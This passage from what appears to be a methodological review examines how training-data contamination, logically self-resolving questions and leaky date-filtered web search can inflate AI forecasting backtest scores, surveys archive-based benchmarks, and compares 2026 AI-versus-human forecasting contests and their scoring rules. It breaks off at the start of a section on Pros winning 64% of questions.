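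Researchers can therefore report different cutoff dates for the same model. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, puts the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at January 2025. Li and colleagues' study of Polymarket questions puts it at January 2026. A question that resolved in mid-2025 is safe to use if the first date is right, but if the second is right, the model might already know the outcome.

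Models' statements about their own training cutoffs are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Grok 4's answers got worse in late 2024, which matches the cutoff stated by its developer, xAI, but the model gave a date a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its answers got worse in September 2023, and the official cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and it had partial knowledge of events in between.

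*FinCutBench* likewise treats a model's knowledge cutoff as gradual. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news to estimate when accuracy starts to fall and when it levels off. The second date is the safer start for a backtest. Tests like these can show when a model's knowledge becomes thin, but they can't show that it learned nothing about later events, and remembering a few of those events is enough to distort a score.

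Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after a model's stated training cutoff. The only strict limit on what a model can have learned in training is its release date, provided its parameters don't change afterwards. Even then, developers can add recent facts to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude app reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

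### Questions that give away their own answers

A model can also infer an answer from the fact that the question is in the test, without remembering the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was No.

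Suppose that in 2024 someone writes 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", each with a 40% chance of Yes. By late 2026, ten have resolved, all Yes, because a No can't be settled until 2030. A researcher who builds a backtest from resolved questions then gets only those ten. An honest forecaster who says 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 on each, while one who always says 100% gets a perfect 0. If the researcher waited until 2030 and used all 100 questions, the honest forecaster's expected score would be 0.24 and the other's would be 0.60.

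The same logic can rule out a Yes. A 2025 backtest might include a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the year of the test can tell that the question could only have resolved already if the answer was No.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. If an honest forecaster would score 0.36 on such questions, recognising them improves the overall average by 0.014 in the first dataset and 0.036 in the second. The second improvement is larger than the gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters. A model that overestimates the chance of change will also do well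 on questions that could only have resolved Yes, even if it doesn't reason about the test.

The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the test date. In the example, the researcher would drop all ten questions and use ones whose deadlines have passed.

Some researchers write backtest questions after the events, using news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have asked about in advance. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on this dataset's earlier questions and gave it no articles. On later questions, it chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding altered questions with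 the opposite answer reduces the bias toward events that happened, but the questions remain oddly specific.

### Polymarket scores before and after the cutoff

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Li and colleagues ran this check on 3,000 Polymarket questions, giving the models only the question text. Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025. The table shows the models' Brier scores.

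| Model | Cutoff according to the study | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

Every model did better on the later questions, the opposite of what leakage would produce. This seems to be mainly because those questions were easier. A constant forecast equal to the share of Yes outcomes scores about 0.233 on the earlier questions and 0.215 on the later ones. That 0.018 improvement is larger than Opus's improvement of 0.014 in the study's detailed breakdown, so Opus did slightly worse on the later questions relative to the constant forecast.

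The study's dividing line of 30 June 2025 also falls before three of the four Claude training cutoffs, so those models' training data could include the outcomes of some "post-cutoff" questions. This hardly matters for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but about 42% of Sonnet 4.6's "post-cutoff" questions resolved before its cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 still scored no better on the later questions than Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that it had memorized few of the outcomes. Scores of about 0.2 on the earlier questions also rule out reliable recall.

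Li and colleagues see signs of memory for prominent events. On the earlier questions, the Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded markets than on the least traded ones, and on the later questions they did worse. But Qwen 32B shows the same reversal, and Li and colleagues say both periods come after its cutoff. If they are right, memory can't explain the reversal in Qwen and may not explain it in Claude. They may be wrong, because their sample starts in 2021 and the earlier half could include questions that were in Qwen's training data.

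### Why scores can drop without leakage

A drop after the cutoff is weak evidence too, since the later questions may be harder. If the two Polymarket periods had come in the opposite order, all six models would have seemed to get worse by 0.010 to 0.031 at the cutoff.

Later questions can also have a longer forecasting horizon. For a model without search, the horizon effectively starts at its training cutoff, regardless of the forecast date used in the test. A question that resolves a year after the cutoff depends on a year of events that are missing from the model's training data.

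Zhang and Stadie tested the check on five leading models, using only questions where leakage should be impossible: ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier score with the crowd's in each. Four of the five models did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A researcher who mistook the midpoint for a cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four had leakage.

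Much of this is probably because the crowd's forecasts were up to date, while the models had no search tools and their information grew more out of date with every month after their cutoffs. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same questions, which resolved between March and July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. With about 670 questions, though, a true gap of 0.04 is still possible for any of the models.

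### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

Zhang and Stadie define leakage as the difference between a model's measured Brier score and its honest score, the one it would get using only legitimate information. They prove that scores alone aren't enough to determine leakage. Suppose a model averages 0.10 on questions that resolved before its cutoff. Its honest score could be 0.10, which would mean no leakage, or 0.25, which would mean leakage of 0.15, or any other value up to 1. Testing the model on more questions would make the measured score more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of possible honest scores.

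They propose two kinds of outside reference. The first is the model's training cutoff date, if it is known. Accuracy from real forecasting should change gradually over time, but the model can only remember outcomes from before the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the Brier score at that date suggests leakage.

The second is a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's edge over the crowd is 0.05 higher before a certain date than after it, and the control's is 0.03 higher. The control's 0.03 must come from the questions and their distance from its cutoff. If these affect both models equally, the remaining 0.02 is leakage, and adding it to a measured Brier score of 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

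To test these methods on planted leakage, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, mixed with news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. Only one model's articles stated the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 copies of its article.

The copy that had read the outcomes gained nothing on questions with no articles, about 0.01 with one article, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. As the formula predicts, leakage was largest where the clean copy's errors were largest. With 64 articles, leakage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, though the formula overestimated leakage on the hardest questions.

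The jump test detected leakage at the right date, with a jump of 0.052 in the contaminated copy and 0.012 in the clean one. But the true average leakage was only 0.024, so adding 0.052 to the contaminated copy's Brier score would have corrected for more than twice the actual leakage. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which made the model favour No on every question. This bias raised its Brier score only slightly before the cutoff, when most answers were No, but by about 0.028 afterwards, when Yes was more common. The jump therefore included the harm to later forecasts as well as the benefit to earlier ones.

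**Results for current models.** Zhang and Stadie then compared five models' edges over the crowd before and after July 2025. They chose GPT-5 as the control before seeing the results. Positive numbers are a sign of leakage.

| Model | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
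| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero. The adjustment subtracts GPT-5's own gap, about 0.04, from every model's gap, so these results depend on whether GPT-5 is a suitable control. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, Qwen's adjusted gap rose to 0.055. The last two gaps are significantly below zero, probably because subtracting GPT-5's gap overcorrects for those models.

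These results also can't rule out moderate leakage. The smallest effects the comparison could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098, about two to four times the average leakage in the planted experiment. Qwen's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so its training text could include outcomes from before and after July 2025, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out in the comparison.

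Zhang and Stadie did find a drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They compared its forecasts on old questions with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the questions resolved, so the earlier models' forecasts can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over those models fell by 0.078 at the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is the best evidence of leakage in a current model's forecasts, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller drop of 0.034 that wasn't significant. Given the planted experiment, it would also be a mistake to treat 0.078 as the correction to GPT-5.5's score.

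### Looking for the memory itself

Other methods test directly whether a model remembers outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied models that read US Federal Reserve statements to help estimate economic growth and inflation. A model reading a 2021 statement may already know that inflation surged in 2022.

For comparison, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models designed to prevent this kind of leakage. It has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text from before the end of that year.

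**Date-only probes.** Arunkumar and colleagues gave each model only the name of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 60% on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it can't have known about. It may have picked up general associations between dates and growth, so 50% is the wrong baseline for detecting memory.

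Seven ordinary models scored between 66% and 83%. Six of them did significantly better than a baseline in which each question went to a ChronoGPT model whose training data predated the answer. The probes detected memorization of which years had strong growth, but they couldn't show whether the models had memorized individual quarters, because few years contained both strong and weak quarters. A similar probe about interest-rate decisions failed altogether, because models whose training data predated the answers scored as high as 79%.

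Next, they compared how well individual versions of ChronoGPT and a similar family, DatedGPT, did on quarters before and after each version's cutoff. If the models remembered outcomes, they should have done better on the earlier quarters. Their results on those quarters ranged from 19 percentage points worse to 12 points better, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. With so few quarters, this test could have missed an effect as large as the one in the date-only probes.

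**Membership scores.** A membership score estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the text's least likely words. Arunkumar and colleagues checked these scores on OLMo 2, whose training corpus is searchable. They searched it for exact passages from Federal Reserve documents, and the latest document with a match was a statement from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. When they compared a document found in the corpus with one of the same type and year that wasn't, the score ranked the first one higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The score mostly reflected differences between periods and document types. Searching the corpus works better, but few developers publish theirs, and a search for exact passages misses texts that reveal an outcome without quoting the document.

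None of this shows that memory improves the forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues fed the models' readings into a system for estimating current growth. The system's error ranged from 3.4% lower to 0.9% higher with models that could have known the future than with time-limited ones. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more.

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ignore what it knows, but this doesn't work well. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found a 52% gap between models given such instructions and models that truly didn't know. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), an earlier paper by Zhang and Stadie, attributes this to models' inability to judge when they learned something. The paper's alternative method breaks a model's reasoning into claims and keeps only those it can date to before the information cutoff. With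 this method, accuracy falls most on tasks where the model had been relying on later information.

Live questions remove both leaked outcomes and logical leakage, but researchers have to wait for the results. Questions that resolved between a model's release and the day of the test are nearly as safe, as long as researchers also avoid logical leakage. But these questions are becoming rarer, since developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that for models with cutoffs in mid-2026, this period contains only a few months of material. Researchers can then test only short-horizon forecasts, and success on those may not carry over to longer horizons.

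Time-limited models allow clean backtests over decades, but the ones Arunkumar and colleagues used have only 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence of how well a leading model forecasts. Zhang and Stadie point out that building a leading model this way wouldn't solve the problem either, because its training would have to end before the first test question, leaving it out of date for later ones. Small time-limited models are more useful as a baseline for measuring how much of what looks like memory is guesswork from dates.

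Adjusted scores are too imprecise to rank models. Qwen's adjustment of 0.020 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.063 to 0.074, far wider than the gaps between most leading systems. A large jump at a model's cutoff is still a good reason to distrust its backtest. Forecasts made before the outcomes occurred are the most convincing baseline for detecting such a jump. Benchmarks that archive live forecasts, as ForecastBench does, make this check possible for later models.

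## When search results reveal the outcome

A model whose training ended before an event can still learn the outcome in a backtest by searching the web. Researchers usually try to prevent this by limiting the search engine to pages from before the information cutoff. This works only if the engine has the correct date for each page and the page hasn't changed since.

### How later information gets past a date filter

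*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of date filters failing. One question, posed in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that dates from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but the site listed related stories next to the text, including one about a launch in December 2023.

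A page can contain information newer than the date printed on it, so checking that date isn't enough. One page about NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. For a question on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filtered search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war.

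Even if every page is old, a search engine ranks them with today's algorithm. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. They can't prove that the pandemic caused this ranking, but it seems likely. Inspecting pages one by one can't catch this kind of leakage, because no page contains information from after the cutoff.

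Some search services write a summary instead of returning a list of pages. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives an example from one such service. When the researchers asked it about a company's shares as of July 2024, it gave the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a finance website, and inferred that the earlier price had probably been lower.

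### How often date-filtered search leaks

El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They fetched roughly 100 pages per question from each engine and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the question's outcome.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
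| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests or states the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that states the answer | 41% | 55% |

When people graded 134 of the pages, they gave the same grade as the model 76% of the time. A system that reads only five pages per question would encounter leaks less often than the table shows. Leaks are more common for older cutoffs because the pages have had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages leaked for cutoffs in 2021 and 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

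To measure how leakage affects scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages, about 74 per question. It improved to 0.108 with only the pages that stated or strongly suggested the answer, so search helped this model only through leakage.

All 93 questions had at least one page that stated the answer, so the average effect in a backtest would be smaller. If 41% of questions have such a page, the model always finds it, and nothing leaks on the rest, the overall score improves by about 0.055. That is still larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five Prophet Arena models mentioned earlier.

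### The AIA Forecaster audit

To limit leakage in their own backtests, Alur and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites and pages that repeatedly leaked later information, such as share-price charts and the Wikipedia articles of chess players. They had a language model flag search results that seemed to reveal later events, and then checked 502 results by hand.

The model flagged 236 of 4,411 results. In the hand-checked sample, only 16 of the 81 flagged results were real leaks, and the model missed 9 leaks among the 421 unflagged results. Alur and colleagues conclude that about 1.65% of all results leaked.

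The true rate is probably closer to 3%. Flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample but only 5% of all results, so the sample exaggerates the share of leaks that the model catches. Applying each group's error rate separately gives about 47 leaks among the flagged results and 89 among the 4,175 unflagged ones, or 3.1% in total. (This assumes that the checked results were a random selection from each group.)

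Alur and colleagues then tested how much leakage had helped their system on ForecastBench. Its Brier score was originally 0.1159, and 0.1161 without the flagged results. In what they call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score was 0.1166. They conclude that leakage made no material difference.

Neither test rules out a material effect from leaks. The first keeps the leaks that the model missed, which may be most of them. The second keeps questions with one to four flags, although a single page can give away the answer. Search improved the score on this benchmark by only 0.009, from 0.123 to 0.114. If leaks had improved 7% of the forecasts by as much as they did in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, they would account for the whole gain.

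In the report, leakage also changed a ranking. On a second benchmark, built from busy prediction markets, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than the market price (0.1106) and every other model. Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and they dismissed the result as a mirage. The amount of leakage therefore depends on what a model searches for as well as on the search service, so finding no leakage in one model's searches doesn't rule it out for another model.

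### Screening pages before the model sees them

Some newer benchmarks screen each search result and pass on only those that seem safe. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in 1,000 of the other results. Because they reviewed only 1,000 of the others, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

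Wang and colleagues used a language model to review pages in their tests of forecasting agents. They gave it neither the question nor the answer, because a reviewer given the outcome may reject a page for agreeing with it. They cite another benchmark whose filter withheld a genuine forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement. Their own reviewer withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When they had it re-examine 3,087 pages more carefully, it found 14 that it should have withheld.

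Screening can also make a model look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. The original version could have misled a forecaster at the time, but screening removes the page from the backtest.

### Hindcast's Reddit archive

A safer method is to let models search only a stored copy of older material. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 Polymarket markets using an archive of public Reddit discussions. The archive holds about 221,000 posts and 18 million comments from 20 Reddit communities, written between January 2024 and January 2026. The posts and comments come from monthly copies, so later edits don't appear.

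Every post and comment has an exact creation time. Whenever a model searches the archive, opens a thread or looks up an author, the database returns only items created before the cutoff for that market. The database applies this rule to every request, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The developers ran nine open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each model forecast every market both from memory alone and after up to three rounds of research. Research improved the Brier score of eight models, and the average over all nine fell from 0.268 to 0.238. The largest Qwen model had the best final score, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. The developers think its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

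The Reddit archive helped forecasts most on sports, awards and trading, and hurt them most on entertainment. Most of the entertainment markets were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all of them resolved No. Models without the archive usually predicted No, while models with it often wrongly treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach the top.

### Forecast-Dojo and other news archives

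Forecast-Dojo, by Ye and colleagues, replays 230 Polymarket events using 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. Its search tool first removes articles dated after the forecast, then ranks the rest. The tool for opening an article checks the date again.

The weak point is the date assigned to each article. For 59% of articles, it is the publication date given in the page's data, for 28% it is a modification date, and for only 13% it is the date the web crawler saved the page. If a newspaper updated a story and the crawler saved the new version, the archive could show it under the old date. To reduce this risk, the developers had a language model check the 15 most relevant articles on each event for leaks and dropped any event where it found one. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their news archive by including only pages that the crawler saved before the cutoff.

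The developers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b. Research tools improved every model's Brier score, by 18% on average, and raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's top answer from 44% to 58%. Without tools, four models scored worse than if they had assigned equal probability to every possible outcome. The tools also let models run code, so some of the gain may not come from news.

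In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained and tested forecasting models with an offline collection of about a million news articles. They left a wider safety margin by using only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution. The margin helps because newspapers sometimes report an event after the answer is already public. Even with this restriction, the articles raised the models' accuracy by 9–18%. FutureSim also uses stored news, and Goel and colleagues disabled its agents' web tools.

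FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, uses a larger archive to develop its own system. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the question resolved. The company's server enforces a cutoff for each question, so the agent can't retrieve anything later. But later events can still affect which saved pages rank highest. According to Wang and colleagues, the search tool in an earlier edition ordered pages by live Google results, and its developers acknowledged the possible leak.

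### How a clean archive can still flatter

An archive with no leaks can still exaggerate foresight if developers choose questions that it answers well. Hindcast started with 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No, used a language model to search the archive for evidence on both sides, and kept only markets where the evidence strongly supported the side that won. This filter was meant to ensure that the models had something to find, but it also removed markets where Reddit was misleading.

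Suppose Reddit favours the eventual winner in 70% of markets, and a forecaster always gives 80% to the side that Reddit favours. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.22 over all markets, which is not much better than chance, but 0.04 over only the markets where Reddit was right. The effect in Hindcast is probably much smaller, because the models did their own searches and found strong evidence on fewer than half of the markets. Forecast-Dojo also drops events with too little evidence, but the language model that judges this isn't told the outcome.

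The choice of cutoff can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Hindcast sets the cutoff one day before each market closes, when much of the relevant information may already be public. Its developers write that, in subjects such as sports, "an agent that has found the right thread can read the answer back". If the answer were already public for 30% of markets, and a model scored close to 0 on those and 0.22 on the rest, its average would be about 0.15.

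In practice, most of Hindcast's cutoffs are earlier than this rule would set them. The archive ends on 31 January 2026, so that date is the cutoff for markets that closed later. The median gap between cutoff and close is 23 days. The earlier cutoffs make it less likely that the answer was already public, but the average score now mixes forecasts made a day before close with forecasts made several weeks before.

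The developers tested whether timing mattered by moving the cutoff for two small models from a quarter of the way through each market's life to its end. With the archive, one model, Qwen3-8B, scored between 0.215 and 0.224 at every cutoff. The developers take this as evidence that the benefit of research doesn't come from late cutoffs. But most of the markets closed after the archive ended, so a later cutoff often can't have given the models anything new to read.

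Comparing each forecast with the market price at the cutoff would show how much information was already public, but it puts the models at a disadvantage because traders can use information that the archive lacks.

### Separating leaks, news and judgement

Search can improve a forecast by revealing the outcome, which a backtest must prevent, or by supplying news from before the cutoff, which a backtest allows. Systems can also differ in judgement, meaning how well they use the same information.

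Wang and colleagues ran eight models without search, with a frozen archive, with screened web search, and with both. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much of the gain from search comes from leaks and how much from permitted news.

| Setting | Average Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| No search | 53.0 |
| Frozen archive | 55.7 |
| Screened web search | 56.5 |
| Both | 56.4 |

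The archive can't contain later pages, so its gain of 2.7 points should come from permitted news. Web search adds only 0.9 points more, or about 0.0075 on the Brier score. Some of that may be leakage the reviewer missed, but some probably comes from useful pages the archive lacks. Adding web search to the archive helped most on technology, health and culture, where the best source is often a company's or regulator's own website.

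The experiment can't isolate judgement, because each model chose what to read. Across the eight models, the number of pages read had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the gain from search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points from the full set-up. Kimi K3, one of the two models that read the most, gained 5.8 points.

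The software around a model can also affect how much research it does. FutureSearch ran the same models with the same prompts and frozen pages, using both its own software and the model developers'. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 with its developer's software, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same effort setting.

To isolate judgement, organisers would have to give all systems the same documents, in the same order and with the same cutoff date, and turn off every other source of information. The questions would have to resolve after every model's training cutoff. Organisers would also need to score each system without documents, since one model may have learned more in training.

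The invented scores below show how such a test could explain one system's lead over another.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own web searches with a date filter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Same searches with leaked pages removed | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Same documents for both systems | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Here, 0.03 of A's lead comes from leaked pages and 0.01 from finding better documents. None of it comes from judgement.

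Prophet Arena comes close to this design because it gives every model the same articles, but it also gives them market prices. Chandak and colleagues gave every model the same five passages per question and no prices. Their own model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on their test questions. Since the passages were the same, the advantage must come from better judgement or prior knowledge. They had trained the model on about 50,000 questions based on news up to April 2025, which could have improved both.

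A test with fixed documents doesn't measure the skill of finding evidence, which is a legitimate part of forecasting. Its results also depend on who chose the documents, because five passages may omit a key fact that a better researcher would have found. Organisers could reduce this problem by pooling the pages that the systems found in their own searches. They would still need to report the results alongside those from open research, since people who use a forecasting system usually want it to find the evidence as well.

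### Checking archives against live forecasts

FutureSearch says that rankings from its archive track rankings from live questions, citing its own research. It also reports that its forecaster, developed mostly on the archive, placed first among 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026. Both claims are encouraging, but they come from a company with a product to sell. Comparing rankings also can't reveal leakage that helps every system equally, because it improves all the scores without changing the order.

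Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets in August 2025, with market prices blocked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. The outcomes couldn't leak because they hadn't happened yet, so search clearly helps when the news is recent. But the questions differed from those in the backtests and had short horizons, so the result doesn't show whether leakage had improved the backtest scores.

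The sample is also too small for that purpose. FutureSearch found that the difference between two systems on about 1,800 shared questions had a margin of error of roughly ±0.003. On 64 questions with similar variation, the margin would be about ±0.016, so an effect larger than the whole gain from search on ForecastBench could go undetected.

The main experiments in Hindcast and Forecast-Dojo include no live forecasts. To check for leakage directly, researchers could record a system's live forecasts while the questions are open, then rerun the same version on those questions later, using the archive and the original forecast dates. If the archive run scored better by more than the normal variation between runs, leakage would be the likely cause. If it scored worse, the archive would probably be missing useful pages. These effects could cancel out in the average score, so researchers should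 also read the search records for the questions where the forecast changed most.

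## How the scoring rule shapes the 2026 comparisons of AI and humans

In a live contest, forecasters predict events that haven't happened yet, so no training data or search result can contain the outcomes. Three live contests compared AI systems with skilled human forecasters in 2026, and their headline results differed. AI systems won the Metaculus Cup. In FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for AI, a team of bots finished just behind a team of professionals. ForecastBench's organisers concluded that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters.

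The contests differ in when they score a forecast, whose forecasts they compare it with, and how they handle missing forecasts. Both these differences and luck explain some of the disagreement between their results.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is open to people and bots. Metaculus adds new questions every week and offers $5,000 in prizes. Entrants earn Peer points for as long as they have a forecast on an open question, and Metaculus ranks them by their total points across all questions.

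AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, and that no AI had won before. A year earlier, the best AI system, built by the London start-up Mantic, came eighth out of 549, five places below the crowd's combined forecast.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings in the 2026 contest on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and then by the bots of Cassi and Mantic with 557 and 533. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article credited to an AI agent, names Mantic as the winner. If that is right, Mantic made up 128 points on laertes and took the lead in the last weeks. The headline is wrong to describe the 676 entrants as superforecasters, since anyone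 can enter.

### Is constant updating unfair?

Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer who compares bots with people, urged caution about Mantic's eighth place in 2025. Most entrants were amateurs, some of whom had answered only a handful of questions, and there were only 60 questions. The rules also favour bots, because entrants gain by forecasting early, answering every question and revising often, and a bot can do all of this without getting tired.

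An example shows how much revising a forecast can matter. A question is open for 20 days and resolves Yes. News at the end of day 10 raises the correct probability from 50% to 90%. A bot reacts at once but is too cautious, while a person makes the right forecast but doesn't return to the question until day 18.

| Days | Person | Bot | Person's daily lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
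| 11–17 | 50% | 85% | −53.1 |
| 18–20 | 90% | 85% | +5.7 |

The bot is ahead by an average of 17.7 points while the question is open, but the person would be ahead by 5.7 points if only the forecasts at closing counted.

A counterargument is that keeping up with the news is part of forecasting. Anyone who relied on the person's forecast on day 14 would have been badly misinformed. Good Judgment calls updating an essential part of superforecasting. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes speed as AI's main advantage. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A person could do the same, but probably not for every question in the tournament.

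The charge combines foresight with a separate advantage, the points gained by answering more questions than other people. The bot's lead on days 11–17 counts as foresight because it comes from comparing forecasts on the same question at the same moment, when both forecasters could have read the news. The Cup's ranking adds the two advantages together, so it is a reasonable guide to which system would be most useful for monitoring many questions but a poor guide to who has the best judgement on any one question.

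### FutureEval scores the forecast at closing

FutureEval removes most of the reward for updating by counting only the forecasts in place when a question closes. *FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the tournament held from January to April 2026. Ten Pros, whom Metaculus chooses for their track records and clear reasoning, answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period.

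The bots had no access to the Pros' forecasts, but the Pros could see and discuss each other's. A Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return used information up to three days older than the bots'. This gap would matter most on questions that resolved within days.

Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots based on their results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so bots that had been lucky on those questions had no reason to be lucky again on the ones both sides answered.

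The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the Pros gave it. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
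| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

If the Pros gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it 57%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it 69.1%, and −0.26 means 69.8%.

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The interval in the table is a calculation from that p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is closer to zero but says less about which team is better. (The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

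### The Pros won 64% of the questions

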